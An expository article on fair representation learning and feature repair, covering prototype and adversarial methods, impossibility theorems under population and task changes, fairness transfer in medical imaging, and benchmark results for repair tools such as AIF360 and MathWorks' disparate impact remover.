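Quantile repair by ethnicity requires knowing every new applicant's ethnicity, but a learned representation can avoid this. A regulator with access to S uses past data to train a transformation that hides S. The regulator then applies the transformation to each new applicant's features and gives lenders only the output, called the representation. As with any complete repair, hiding S perfectly would guarantee demographic parity for every model trained on the representation.

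Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, call this division of labour "separation of concerns" and consider it the one advantage unique to these methods. A lender that builds its own models has better-understood options, such as setting a different threshold for each group if it is allowed to use S at decision time. The case for learned representations therefore depends on whether one representation can serve many users.

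### Prototypes in place of applicants

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, introduced the idea a year before quantile repair. They described each person by their resemblance to a small set of prototypes, which are invented records with the same features as the real ones. The share of prototype *k* in the description of person *x* is

M<sub>k</sub>(*x*) = exp(−d(*x*, v<sub>k</sub>)) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(−d(*x*, v<sub>j</sub>)),

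where v<sub>k</sub> is the prototype's position and d is a distance. The shares add up to 1. Suppose there is one feature, with prototypes at 0 and 3. A person with the value 1 is at distances of 1 and 2 from them, so their shares are 73% and 27%. The lender receives these two shares instead of the original value.

Training moves the prototypes to minimise a loss with three parts:

L = A<sub>z</sub>L<sub>z</sub> + A<sub>x</sub>L<sub>x</sub> + A<sub>y</sub>L<sub>y</sub>.

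L<sub>z</sub> measures how far the groups differ by adding up, over all prototypes, the gap between the two groups' average shares. L<sub>x</sub> measures how much information the representation loses, as the squared error in reconstructing each record from its shares. In the example, the reconstruction is 0.27 × 3 = 0.81, and the true value is 1. L<sub>y</sub> is the error in predicting an outcome. Each prototype has a score between 0 and 1, and a person's prediction is the average of these scores, weighted by the person's shares. The constants A<sub>z</sub>, A<sub>x</sub> and A<sub>y</sub> set how much each term counts. Because L<sub>y</sub> uses the labels of a particular task, the regulator needs at least one task in mind.

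Zemel and colleagues expected their representation to work for other tasks too. An impartial party would build it once, and vendors could then use it to "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier".

They tested the method on German Credit, on Adult, and on the records of 147,473 patients, where the task was to predict whether a person would spend any time in hospital that year. On all three, it made the gap between groups very small and kept accuracy fairly high. On Adult, men's and women's average shares of any one prototype differed by at most 0.0027. To test whether one representation could serve other tasks, they trained it to predict income without revealing sex, then used it to predict age, which they had left out of the inputs. Compared with a prediction from the original features, accuracy fell by less than 7%, and the gap between men and women fell by more than 97%.

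That test used a linear predictor, the only kind their proof covers. If the groups have the same average share of every prototype, any weighted sum of the shares has the same average in both groups. Other rules can still separate the groups. Suppose there are two prototypes and everyone in group A has a 50% share of each. In group B, half the people have a 10% share of the first prototype and half have 90%. The averages match, so L<sub>z</sub> is zero, but a lender that approves people with more than an 80% share of the first prototype approves half of group B and nobody in group A. Linear residualisation has the same weakness.

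The regulator could prevent this by drawing one prototype at random for each person, according to their shares, and releasing only the result. Any rule based on the drawn prototype would then approve both groups at the same rate, but two people with identical records could get different decisions.

The method also still needed group labels. In the version that Zemel and colleagues tested, the distance uses different feature weights for each group, so the regulator has to know each new applicant's group. Later methods generally use S only during training.

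### A second network that looks for the protected attribute

The prototypes were a fallback from an earlier plan, which Zemel, Wu and colleagues recalled in *Learning Fair Representations* (2023), a talk they gave when the paper won an award. One function would encode the data, another would reconstruct the original record from the code, and a third would predict S from the code. They would train the encoder to allow a good reconstruction but a bad prediction of S. They trained the functions in turn, but the training was unstable.

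Researchers later made the plan work with neural networks, and it became known as adversarial removal. An encoder turns a record into a representation, a predictor uses the representation to predict the outcome, and an adversary uses it to predict S. With L<sub>Y</sub> for the predictor's error and L<sub>S</sub> for the adversary's, training looks for

min over encoder and predictor, max over adversary, of L<sub>Y</sub> − γL<sub>S</sub>,

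where γ sets the importance of hiding S. At each step, the adversary adjusts to predict S better from the current representation. The encoder then adjusts to make the adversary's predictions worse while keeping the predictor's accurate. Training succeeds when the adversary can do no better than guess.

In the invented city, lenders know only an applicant's postcode, so the encoder would have to give North and South the same output to hide race completely. That output would be useless for predicting repayment, because postcode predicts repayment only through race. With more features, the encoder can keep any information that predicts repayment without revealing race.

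In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) proposed adversarial removal for data that third parties would use for unknown purposes. They matched different adversarial objectives to demographic parity, equalized odds and a weaker version of equalized odds, and found that the choice of objective was crucial to how fair the predictions were.

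An adversary's failure to predict S does not prove that S is gone, just as Bob's failure did not prove that a data set was safe. If the encoder outputs 0.501 for North and 0.499 for South, an adversary that is still learning may miss the difference, but a lender can multiply the numbers by 1,000 and recover every postcode.

Cerrato and colleagues turned this into a theorem. If every layer of a network gives different outputs for different inputs, someone could in principle reverse the calculation and recover the original record. The representation Z then contains exactly as much information about S as the original features X:

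I(Z; S) = I(X; S),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. They apply the theorem to networks whose activation function, the step that bends each layer's output, never gives two inputs the same value.

That condition alone is not enough, because the weights can also merge records. A layer that adds the degree and licence columns from the earlier hiring example gives the same output for a person with only a degree and a person with only a licence. Trained weights rarely produce such exact ties. The theorem also does not cover networks that add random noise, round their outputs, or use the common activation function ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero.

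Cerrato and colleagues then tested eight methods on six data sets. They ran automated searches for the best predictor of S, about 110,000 in all, whereas earlier papers had usually checked for S with a few classifiers. They concluded that methods without randomness or rounding have serious problems removing S, although their representations can look fair at first.

### Three kinds of user

Suppose the regulator solves these problems, and nobody can predict S from the representation in the data used to build it. In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) asked what this would guarantee once other people used the representation. They distinguished users by their aims.

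| User | Aim | What a fair representation has to ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | To disadvantage one group | Every possible classifier is fair |
| Accuracy-driven | To predict as accurately as possible, ignoring fairness | Every most accurate classifier is fair |
| Fairness-driven | To be fair and reasonably accurate | At least one such classifier exists |

The promise to make any classifier fair is a promise of protection against malicious users, and most of the theorems concern them.

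The user's aim also affects whether it is safe to add a feature. An extra feature can only increase a malicious user's ability to discriminate and a fairness-driven user's ability to be fair. For an accuracy-driven user, the same feature can widen or narrow the gap in error rates, depending on the other features. Nobody can therefore certify a feature on its own, just as the employer in the earlier hiring example could not certify the degree column without looking at the licence column.

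### When the population changes

Demographic parity compares groups' approval rates within a particular population. Lechner and colleagues proved that no useful representation can guarantee parity for every population. If a representation gives different outputs to at least two people, then in some population a classifier based on it has group approval rates more than 90 percentage points apart.

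The proof starts with any rule that uses the representation to approve some people and refuse others. The rule must approve someone in one group and refuse someone in the other, because otherwise it would give everyone the same decision. Now suppose the population changes so that everyone in the first group shares the features of the approved person, and everyone in the second shares those of the refused person. The same rule, using the same representation, then approves all of the first group and none of the second.

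Real populations seldom change that much, but a moderate change can be enough. Suppose a representation sorts applicants into two cells. At design time, each cell contains half of group A and half of group B, so an applicant's cell reveals nothing about their group. Later, a lender opens a branch whose applicants are distributed differently.

| | Group A in cell 1 | Group B in cell 1 | Ratio if the lender approves cell 1 |
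|---|---|---|---|
| At design time | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| At the new branch | 70% | 40% | 0.57 |

The lender need not be malicious. If people in cell 1 repay more often, an accuracy-driven lender will also prefer them, and its disparate impact ratio will fall well below 0.8. A fairness-driven lender can equalise the rates only by ignoring the representation. If it approves a share *p* of cell 1 and a share *q* of cell 2, equal rates require

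0.7*p* + 0.3*q* = 0.4*p* + 0.6*q*,

which holds only if *p* = *q*. A quantile repair that keeps using its original ranks can go out of date in the same way.

Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a designer whose data contain 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. They argue that parity at the branch depends on the ratio of 80 to 37, which the designer could not have known. But a change in the groups' sizes does not break parity by itself. If the branch's applicants were random samples of their groups, the expected approval rates would still be equal. The actual rates would differ by chance, since with a true approval rate of 50%, the observed rate among 37 applicants has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The guarantee fails when the kinds of people within each group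 change, as in the two-cell example.

Such changes are common. University applicants differ between programmes and from year to year, and loan applicants differ with the branch and the size of the loan. Earlier papers reported success because they measured fairness on the same population the representation was designed for, often without naming that population. For instance, Zemel and colleagues required a random member of each group to have the same chance of matching each prototype, but did not specify which population that member should be drawn from.

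### Two tasks with the same people

Equalized odds depends on the true outcome, so it can fail when the task changes even if the population stays the same. Suppose a bank gives one representation of its customers to two departments. The loan department predicts who will repay, and the accounts department predicts who will keep their account open. Lechner and colleagues proved that, if the groups differ in their rates of either outcome, no representation can both

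- allow each department to predict its outcome perfectly, and
- guarantee equalized odds for every classifier on both tasks.

*Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations* (Lechner and Ben-David, 2022) corrected the original theorem by adding a missing exception. The theorem does not hold when the two tasks have exactly opposite labels, as "will repay" and "will default" do.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose that perfect classifiers exist for both tasks. A malicious loan officer could then approve exactly the customers who will keep their accounts. Equalized odds must hold for this rule too, so the share of repayers who keep their accounts must be the same in both groups. Call it *p*, and call the corresponding share of defaulters *q*. The accounts department could also misuse the perfect repayment classifier, so the share of account keepers who repay must be equal across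 groups as well. If the groups' repayment rates are *a* and *b*, this means

*ap* / [*ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*] = *bp* / [*bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*],

which simplifies to *pq*(*a* − *b*) = 0. The same argument for people who close their accounts gives (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*) = 0. If *a* and *b* differ, one of *p* and *q* must be 0 and the other 1. Either the account keepers are exactly the repayers, or they are exactly the defaulters, so the two tasks have identical or opposite labels. If the groups differ only in how many keep their accounts, the same proof works with the tasks swapped.

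For example, suppose 60 of 100 customers repay in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. In both groups, half of the repayers and a quarter of the defaulters keep their accounts.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Account keepers who repay | 30 | 20 |
| Account keepers who default | 10 | 15 |
| Share of account keepers who repay | 75% | 57% |

If the accounts department uses the repayment classifier to predict who will stay, its true positive rate is 75% in group A and 57% in group B.

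An honest accounts department has no reason to do this, because it has a perfect classifier for its own task. Perfect predictions always satisfy equalized odds, since every group has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%. For users who want accurate predictions, this theorem is therefore a much smaller problem than the one about changing populations.

A regulator that cares about a single task can meet the malicious-user standard for equalized odds by releasing only each person's correct outcome, but it would then have solved the task itself. No representation can guarantee calibrated yes-or-no decisions, even for one task, unless the groups' overall success rates are equal. This is because a user can always approve everyone, and the approved members of each group then succeed at that group's overall rate.

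### Approximate guarantees for some tasks

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, replied that a regulator can still offer useful guarantees if it accepts approximate fairness and the population stays the same. They describe a representation by two numbers:

- α is the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions over the representation. It is 0 if nobody can predict S.
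- β is 1 minus the total variation distance between people with a positive outcome and people with a negative one. It is 0 if the representation predicts the outcome perfectly.

For demographic parity, α is enough, because no user's approval rates can differ by more than the total variation distance, whatever the task.

Equalized odds requires a small β as well. In the following example, each cell again contains half of each group, so α is 0.

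| | A, would repay | A, would not | B, would repay | B, would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Cell 2 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A lender that approves everyone in cell 1 approves both groups at the same rate, but it approves every good borrower in group A and none in group B. This can happen because the cells do not predict repayment in the population as a whole, so β is 1. If β were 0 as well as α, the representation would determine the outcome and be independent of S, so it would also be independent of S among people with the same outcome. Every classifier that uses the representation would then satisfy equalized odds.

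Shen and colleagues proved upper bounds on seven measures of unfairness, covering parity, equalized odds and calibration, that grow linearly with α and β. The bounds hold even if the user is malicious and the regulator doesn't know the task in advance, but they are useful only for outcomes that the representation predicts well. Earlier guarantees for equalized odds, including those of Madras and colleagues, required the task's labels.

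When the groups have different success rates, α and β cannot both be 0. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other repay, a perfect prediction of repayment has a 20-point gap in approvals, so α is at least 0.2. Zhao and Gordon (2022), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, derived a lower limit on the sum of the two groups' error rates when both groups must have the same approval rate. In the repayment example, a classifier that approves a share *r* of each group makes errors on at least |0.6 − *r*| of one group and |0.4 − *r*| of the other, and these add up to at least 0.2. The employer who hired 45 people from each group, when 60 and 30 were qualified, had an error rate of 15% in each group, and the sum equals the limit of 0.3 for those groups.

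Calculating α for Shen and colleagues' guarantees requires finding the best possible predictor of S, which was also the difficulty with Feldman and colleagues' certificate. The regulator cannot calculate β for an unknown task, so the user has to do it. In experiments on tabular data, images and faces, predictions for tasks the designers had not considered became fairer, and every calculated limit held.

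Shen and colleagues say that their work complements the impossibility results, and the two are compatible. In the two-cell example, α was 0 at design time and 0.3 at the new branch. The original promise of equal rates was false at that branch, but measuring α again there would have given the correct limit of 30 points. Lechner and Ben-David similarly want anyone who claims that a representation is fair to specify which tasks and populations the claim covers, and ideally to make it possible to test a new task with a limited sample.

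### Fairness at other hospitals

The theorems do not establish how much fairness a model usually loses when it moves to a new population. Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured this loss for models that diagnose disease from medical images in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024). An X-ray has no column for race or sex to delete, and the whole image acts as a proxy for both.

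In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four protected attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, twelve settings and three random starts. The training methods were ordinary training, two forms of adversarial removal, two methods that give more weight to neglected groups, and one that averages a model's weights over the course of training. They then tested the models on five other X-ray collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

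They measured fairness by underdiagnosis, the share of sick patients a model wrongly clears. Comparing this rate across groups tests one half of equalized odds, not demographic parity. After ordinary training, the gap between age groups reached 30 percentage points on some tasks.

They measured how much each model encoded about a patient's group by freezing its internal representation and training a logistic regression to predict the group from it. Models that encoded more tended to have larger gaps between groups. The correlation between encoding and gap size was 0.82 for age when the task was recognising a healthy X-ray, and 0.59 for sex when the task was detecting a collapsed lung.

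Corrections worked at the training site. The rate at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80. Adversarial removal and one of the reweighting methods closed this gap with similar overall accuracy. But on the healthy-X-ray task, models with smaller underdiagnosis gaps tended to have larger calibration gaps, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.85 depending on the attribute.

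The models' fairness on the Boston data did not reliably predict their fairness elsewhere. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, Yang and colleagues correlated the models' fairness gaps on the Boston data with their gaps on the other collections.

| Correlation between the gaps | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Negative | 5 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 or higher | 8 |

The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere ranged from 0.98, for age and fluid around the lungs, to clearly negative values, such as −0.50 for sex and race together and collapsed lung. In the five negative cases, choosing the fairest model in Boston tended to produce a less fair one elsewhere. The correlation for accuracy was high in every case, so a hospital that checked only accuracy could miss the problem.

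An ordinary model trained in California and tested in Boston illustrates how this happens. In California, it wrongly cleared sick men and women at almost the same rate. In Boston, this error rate was 0.8 percentage points higher for men and 3.9 higher for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points between them.

These correlations compare all the models, including those with no correction, so they do not show that removing group information is useless. A separate test by Yang and colleagues favoured removal. They compared ways to choose a model for a new site using only data from the original one, and measured each choice against the fairest model available at the new site. Across 42 combinations of external collection, task and attribute, choosing the model whose representation revealed least about the patient's group gave smaller gaps, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in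 Boston. Among the training methods, one form of adversarial removal came closest to the fairest model.

A plausible explanation is that a model can have equal error rates in Boston because it uses group information in a way that happens to suit Boston's patients. If the link between group and disease is different elsewhere, the error rates stop being equal. A model with less group information depends less on that link. The theorem about changing populations still applies to such a model, but it describes the worst case, and the experiment measured averages over real hospitals.

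The evidence has some weaknesses. The paper reports p-values below 10⁻⁹⁰ for these comparisons, which the test it names could not produce from 42 values per method. The calculation presumably treated the study's 1,000 random resamples as data points, which would greatly overstate the certainty. Only one external collection recorded race, so the results for race at new sites come from California alone. A logistic regression detects only simple traces of a patient's group, so the models that appeared to encode the least may have encoded more than it detected.

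Yang and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's accuracy and fairness at each hospital that uses it, because a developer's tests cannot guarantee fairness at a new site. They also warn against removing every trace of a protected attribute when that attribute directly affects the disease, as sex does in breast cancer.

### When removal can improve a diagnosis

A hospital may care more about accurate diagnoses for every group than about equal error rates. A model can close the gap in error rates by getting worse for the better-served group, or for everyone, which is known as levelling down. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, asked when hiding S could make predictions more accurate.

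They divide the features of an image into those caused by the disease and those caused by the protected attribute. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the lesion and the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a data set unbiased if skin colour gives no further information about the diagnosis once the lesion is known.

They then proved that hiding S (here, skin colour) cannot be both effective and harmless if the model meets the same kind of data in use as in training. Removal has an effect only if ordinary training picked up skin colour, which happens only if skin colour helps to predict the training labels. It then also helps to predict the labels in use, so removing it does harm. The proof assumes an ideal learner that has unlimited data and ignores features that do not help. Real networks also pick up irrelevant features, so the result is less exact for them.

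The data therefore have to change in the right way between training and use. Jones and colleagues trained models on five medical image collections in 660 runs. They planted a bias against one group in some of the training data, left the rest unaltered, and always tested on unaltered data.

| Training data | Effect of adversarial removal on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | No gain for either group, and a loss in some cases |
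| Altered images for one group | Gains for that group where images strongly revealed S |
| Missing cases for one group | Little benefit |
| Wrong labels for one group | Little benefit |

In every version of the experiment, the effect of removing S depended on how well a model could predict S from the images. Removal did little harm and sometimes helped when S was easy to predict, but it made diagnoses substantially worse for both groups when S was hard to predict. Jones and colleagues suggest that the signs of group and disease overlap more in images of the second kind, so an encoder that removes the signs of group also damages the signs of disease.

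Chest X-rays revealed age, race and sex more strongly than the other images in the study did. This may explain why Yang and colleagues saw so little loss of accuracy in Boston, and is a reason not to expect the same with other kinds of data. The poor results with wrong labels also matter for lending and hiring, where the labels often come from past decisions.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that planted biases are simpler than real ones. A realistic test would need biased data for training and unbiased data for checking the result, but anyone with the unbiased data could train on them instead of removing bias from the biased data.

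## Running a repair on new cases: requirements and benchmark results, 2018–2026

A model trained on repaired features works as intended only for people whose features have gone through the same repair. If the college in the test-score example sets its cut-off of 550 for repaired scores but doesn't repair the scores of new applicants, it will admit exactly the people it would have admitted without any repair. The repair therefore has to keep running for as long as the model is in use.

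### What the repair needs for each new applicant

To repair a new applicant's values, a lender needs the applicant's group, each group's stored distribution and the shared target. MathWorks' *disparateImpactRemover*, a function added to the MATLAB programming environment in 2022, works this way. It returns the repaired training data and an object that stores the transformation. The user then passes each new record to that object along with the person's group. According to the documentation, predictions will be inaccurate without this step. MathWorks also advises against using the group as a separate feature in the model, even though the repair needs it.

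Other toolkits have the same requirement. In *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants*, Zhou and Mareček tested the "disparate impact remover" in AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), IBM's open-source toolkit, and reported that it needs the protected attribute in both the training and the test data. The R package *fairmodels* keeps people in order within their group, so it also needs data on each person's group. Many organisations do not have this information. US credit rules, which Zhou and Mareček quote, generally bar lenders from asking applicants their race or sex.

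Wrong group labels can badly distort a repair's results. If the college records a man with a score of 500 as a woman, his repaired score is 437.5 instead of 625. If it mislabels 10% of the applicants in each group, it admits 22.7% of the women and 14.3% of the men, instead of 15.9% of each, because most of the mislabelled women get in and none of the mislabelled men do. The disparate impact ratio falls to 0.63, below the 80% rule's threshold.

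The stored distributions also have to come from enough people. MathWorks's worked example uses up to 100 ranks, but never more than the number of people in the smallest group, so a data set of 53 women and 47 men gets 47 ranks. The value stored for each rank is an estimate, so with 47 people in a group, a cut-off meant to select the top 10% could easily select 6% or 14% of the group's later members, even if the population stays the same. With 1,000 people, the likely range is 9% to 11%.

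MathWorks also repaired five numerical features of the Adult census data by race and compared each group's rate of high-income predictions with the rate for White people.

| Group, as named in the data | Ratio before repair | Ratio after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Asian-Pac-Islander | 1.72 | 0.97 |
| Black | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Other | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points, but the ratio for Black people hardly changed. MathWorks does not explain why. Tied values may be part of the reason, since more than 90% of people in the Adult data have capital gains below $100. A rank lookup gives the same repaired value to everyone in a group who has no gains, so it cannot make a group in which 5% have gains match one in which 10% do. Combinations of columns may also still reveal race.

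In Zhou and Mareček's tests, the AIF360 remover changed the COMPAS data but left every value in the Adult data unchanged. They suggest this is because the groups differ more in COMPAS. Their measurements give this little support, because the largest difference between groups in any one feature (as total variation distance) was greater in Adult (0.18, for sex) than in COMPAS (0.14, for race). Coarse coding is another possible cause, since they had reduced age, working hours and capital gains to five levels each. Anyone who uses the tool should compare the data before and after the repair.

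### When the stored distributions go out of date

Suppose a repaired feature is normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A lender approves everyone above 1, which is 15.9% of each group. A year later, applicants from one group have improved by half a standard deviation, but the lender still repairs the feature using the old distributions. That group's repaired values now average 0.5, and 30.9% of its applicants are approved. The other group's rate is still 15.9%, so the disparate impact ratio is 0.51. Lechner and colleagues' theorem about changing populations implies that no useful repair can rule out such a disparity.

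A change that is equal for everyone can have the same effect. If the college's test becomes easier and every applicant gains 25 points, women's scores rise by a quarter of their standard deviation and men's by half of theirs. If the college still repairs scores using the old distributions, it admits 22.7% of women and 30.9% of men, a ratio of 0.73.

The lender can re-estimate the distributions from recent applicants, provided it knows their groups. This restores equal approval rates, but if a group's scores rose because its members became better qualified, it also cancels the gain they would have kept under the old distributions. Two people from the same group with identical records can also get different repaired values because they applied in different years.

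Someone also has to notice the drift. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a monitor for this, but only on simulated drift. The monitor checks the gap between groups' approval rates at regular intervals, adds up the amounts by which the gap exceeds 0.11, and raises an alert when the total passes 0.1. The lender's gap of 0.15 adds 0.04 at each check, so the alert comes at the third check. The college's gap is only 0.08, so the monitor never raises an alert, although the ratio of 0.73 fails the 80% rule.

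### Repairing an archive from a small labelled sample

Many organisations hold large archives with no record of anyone's race or religion. In *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten design the repair on a small labelled sample, which they call research data, and then apply it to the archive. Their example is an employer that asks job applicants to fill in a voluntary survey about religion and gender identity.

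The method repairs each feature separately within each category of an unprotected attribute, such as education:

1. It places a grid of evenly spaced points across the range of the labelled sample and estimates each group's distribution on the grid.
2. It calculates a target halfway between the two groups, and a transport plan that gives the share of people at each grid point who should move to each point of the target.
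3. For a new value, it picks one of the two nearest grid points at random, with the nearer one more likely. If the grid has points at 40 and 42, a value of 40.5 goes to 40 with a probability of 75%.
4. It draws the repaired value at random from the plan's shares for that grid point.

The original del Barrio repair can change only the records used to design it, whereas this one can process new records indefinitely. However, this one can give different repaired values to two people with the same record and group.

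Langbridge and colleagues measured the remaining difference between groups by

E = average over *u* of ½ [D(f<sub>0</sub> ‖ f<sub>1</sub>) + D(f<sub>1</sub> ‖ f<sub>0</sub>)],

where f<sub>0</sub> and f<sub>1</sub> are the two groups' distributions of the feature among people with the unprotected attribute *u*. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. One test used 500 labelled and 5,000 archived records from a simulation. The other used 10,000 labelled and 35,222 archived records from Adult, with sex as S.

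| Feature | E in labelled sample, before and after | E in archive, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, first | 7.49, 0.09 | 6.28, 0.39 |
| Simulated, second | 7.27, 0.09 | 6.38, 0.44 |
| Adult, age | 1.11, 0.34 | 0.55, 0.31 |
| Adult, weekly hours | 2.70, 0.53 | 1.31, 0.37 |

The repair removed about 93% of the difference in the simulated dataset. In the Adult dataset, it removed 72% of the difference in working hours but only 43% of the difference in age. The researchers did not train a classifier on the repaired data, so the effect on decisions is unknown.

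Before the repair, E was about twice as high in the labelled Adult sample as in the archive. The researchers take this as a sign that the two came from different populations, which would violate the method's assumption of a stationary population. Sample size may also have contributed, because the labelled sample had the higher E in the simulation too, where both sets came from the same distribution.

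The small sample reduces the number of labels needed to design the repair, but applying it still requires a label for every archived record. Langbridge and colleagues propose estimating the missing labels, and they assume the errors are small. The college example suggests that mislabeling even 10% of records could undo much of the benefit, and Cheng and colleagues' medical data show how uncertain estimates of race can be.

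The labelled people also have to be representative. Zhou and Mareček point out that few customers may answer a bank's survey and that response rates may differ greatly between groups. If the respondents from one group are mostly its stronger applicants, the stored distribution for that group will be too high, and its other members will get ranks that are too low.

Small groups are another difficulty. In the simulation, the smallest combination of group and unprotected attribute made up 5% of the population, or about 25 of the 500 labelled people. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport*, replaces the fixed sample size with a stopping rule. The employer collects labelled records for each combination until another record changes the estimated distribution by less than a small threshold, which the employer must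 choose. This can be expensive. If the rule requires 200 people from a combination that makes up 2% of the population, a random survey needs about 10,000 responses.

### One map for everyone

Zhou and Mareček's own method does without individual labels altogether. It needs only the distribution of the features in each group, which could come from a census, and it applies the same map to everyone. The map splits each value into weighted copies at several new values. Let T(*i* → *j*) be the share of value *i* that it sends to *j*. The groups' repaired distributions are identical if, for every *j*,

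sum over *i* of [P(*i* | A) − P(*i* | B)] × T(*i* → *j*) = 0.

In the invented city, this condition forces the map to treat North and South alike, as a perfect adversarial encoder would have to.

A feature with more values can keep some information but loses most of its usefulness for ranking people. If one group scores higher than the other at every rank, any rule that gives higher scorers a better chance of approval will approve a larger share of that group. A full repair with a single map therefore has to either ignore the score or give some higher scorers a worse chance than some lower scorers. Quantile repair avoids this choice by using a different map for each group.

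Zhou and Mareček mostly used a partial repair, which lets the sum for each *j* differ from zero by up to a chosen limit, such as 0.001. They tested it on the Adult and COMPAS data with a random forest trained on unrepaired records, and repaired only the test records. For race in the Adult data, they repaired years of education and working hours, which have at most 80 combinations of values in their coding. With a limit of 0.001, the paper's bound implies that the total variation distance between the groups on these two features is at most 0.04.

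The partial repair improved the disparate impact ratio about as much as Zemel and colleagues' learned representations did, with more consistent results and a fairly small loss of accuracy. It worked less well for sex than for race. For sex, the researchers had repaired age and working hours, but the random forest relied more on education, which still differed between men and women. When they dropped working hours and repaired age and education instead, the ratio improved and accuracy fell. Tightening the limit to 0.0001 made the results unstable.

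These tests were easier for the method than a real application would be. Zhou and Mareček had no census figures, so they calculated each group's distribution from the labelled data they were repairing. The method assumes that a lender's applicants are a random sample of the population, and the experiments could not show what happens when they are not.

The decision rule also weakens the guarantee. The random forest classified each of a person's weighted copies, and the person got the favourable prediction if copies carrying at least 5% of the weight got it. As with Zemel and colleagues' prototypes, equal averages across groups do not guarantee equal shares of people above a cut-off.

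### Seventeen methods on eight tasks

Friedler and colleagues warned in 2018 about testing on a single split of the data, and later comparisons repeated each test many times. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared 17 methods on eight tasks from five public data sets, using three standard classifiers and four neural networks. They ran each test 50 times.

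One study measured the gap between groups in four ways and tested whether each method changed it significantly. On average across the four measures, the gap shrank significantly in 46% of cases. The figure was 59% for the gap in approval rates, 52% for true positive rates and 24% for overall error rates. Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of cases.

The study also reports that both fairness and performance got worse in 25% of cases, but this figure counts single runs instead of averages over 50 runs, so it cannot be combined with the 46%. It also includes many runs in which the researchers judged a method by a criterion it was not designed for. For example, reject option classification changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. When the researchers tuned it to equalise approval rates, fairness and accuracy both got worse in 1.3% of runs if they measured fairness by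 approval rates, and in 22.6% if they measured it by error rates.

The totals cover methods that work in very different ways. The table compares the disparate impact remover, which is the AIF360 version of Feldman and colleagues' repair, with four other methods. The ranks are averages across tasks and models, and 1 is best.

| Method | What it changes | Rank for accuracy | Rank for equal approval rates | Best trade-off |
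|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact remover | Feature values | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Learned fair representations | All features, replaced by new ones | 14 | 2 | 10% |
| Reweighting | How much each training record counts | 4 | 5 | 13% |
| Fairway | Which records to train on, and the training itself | 2 | 10 | 30% |
| Reject option, tuned for approval rates | Final decisions | 11 | 4 | 17% |

The last column gives the share of comparisons in which a method had the best balance of fairness and performance, counting a tie as a win for each tied method. Chen and colleagues judged this balance against a crude baseline that replaces a random share of a model's predictions with the most common answer. The baseline narrows the gap between groups simply by making the model worse, so a useful method has to strike a better balance than the baseline does.

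By this measure, the remover came second overall, and it was one of only seven methods that significantly improved fairness in more than half of the cases. But it was only average at equalising approval rates, which is its purpose, so its good overall result probably came more from preserving accuracy. Its results also varied widely by task. It had the best trade-off in 50% of comparisons on COMPAS with sex as S and 46% on Adult with race, but in 11% on Adult with sex and none on a bank's marketing data with age.

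### Feature repair on private synthetic data

The remover did much worse in a July 2026 benchmark. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) studied models trained on artificial records that organisations release in place of real ones to protect privacy. The software that creates these records adds random noise to meet a standard called differential privacy. Under this standard, changing one person's record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>, so a smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

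The study applied eight methods from AIF360 to four data sets, three of them real, with twelve values of ε from 0.05 to 20. It used three types of classifier, repeated each test 20 times and measured the results on held-out original records.

The remover's results nearly matched those of models with no fairness correction, and in some cases both fairness and accuracy were slightly worse. Angelozzi and Arcolezi attribute this to their data preparation, which was the same for all methods and did not meet the remover's requirements. In the Adult data, they had deleted years of education, capital gains and capital losses, and had grouped ages into five-year bands and working hours into five ranges. They had also coded categorical features such as marital status as arbitrary whole numbers.

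Ranking numbers that stand for unordered categories makes no sense. If 0 means divorced, 1 married and 2 never married, the midpoint between divorced and never married is married. The benchmark therefore shows that the remover fails on badly prepared data, but it provides little evidence about whether privacy noise itself harms feature repair. It also shows how easily someone could run the remover on unsuitable data and assume that it had worked.

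Other methods did better. Across all eight methods, the gap between groups shrank in 74% of matched comparisons for approval rates and in 73% for true positive rates, though the gap in accuracy grew slightly on average. The most reliable methods were reweighting, reject option classification and a method that adjusts decisions to equalise error rates. The last two change decisions based on group, so, like quantile repair, they need each person's group label at decision time.

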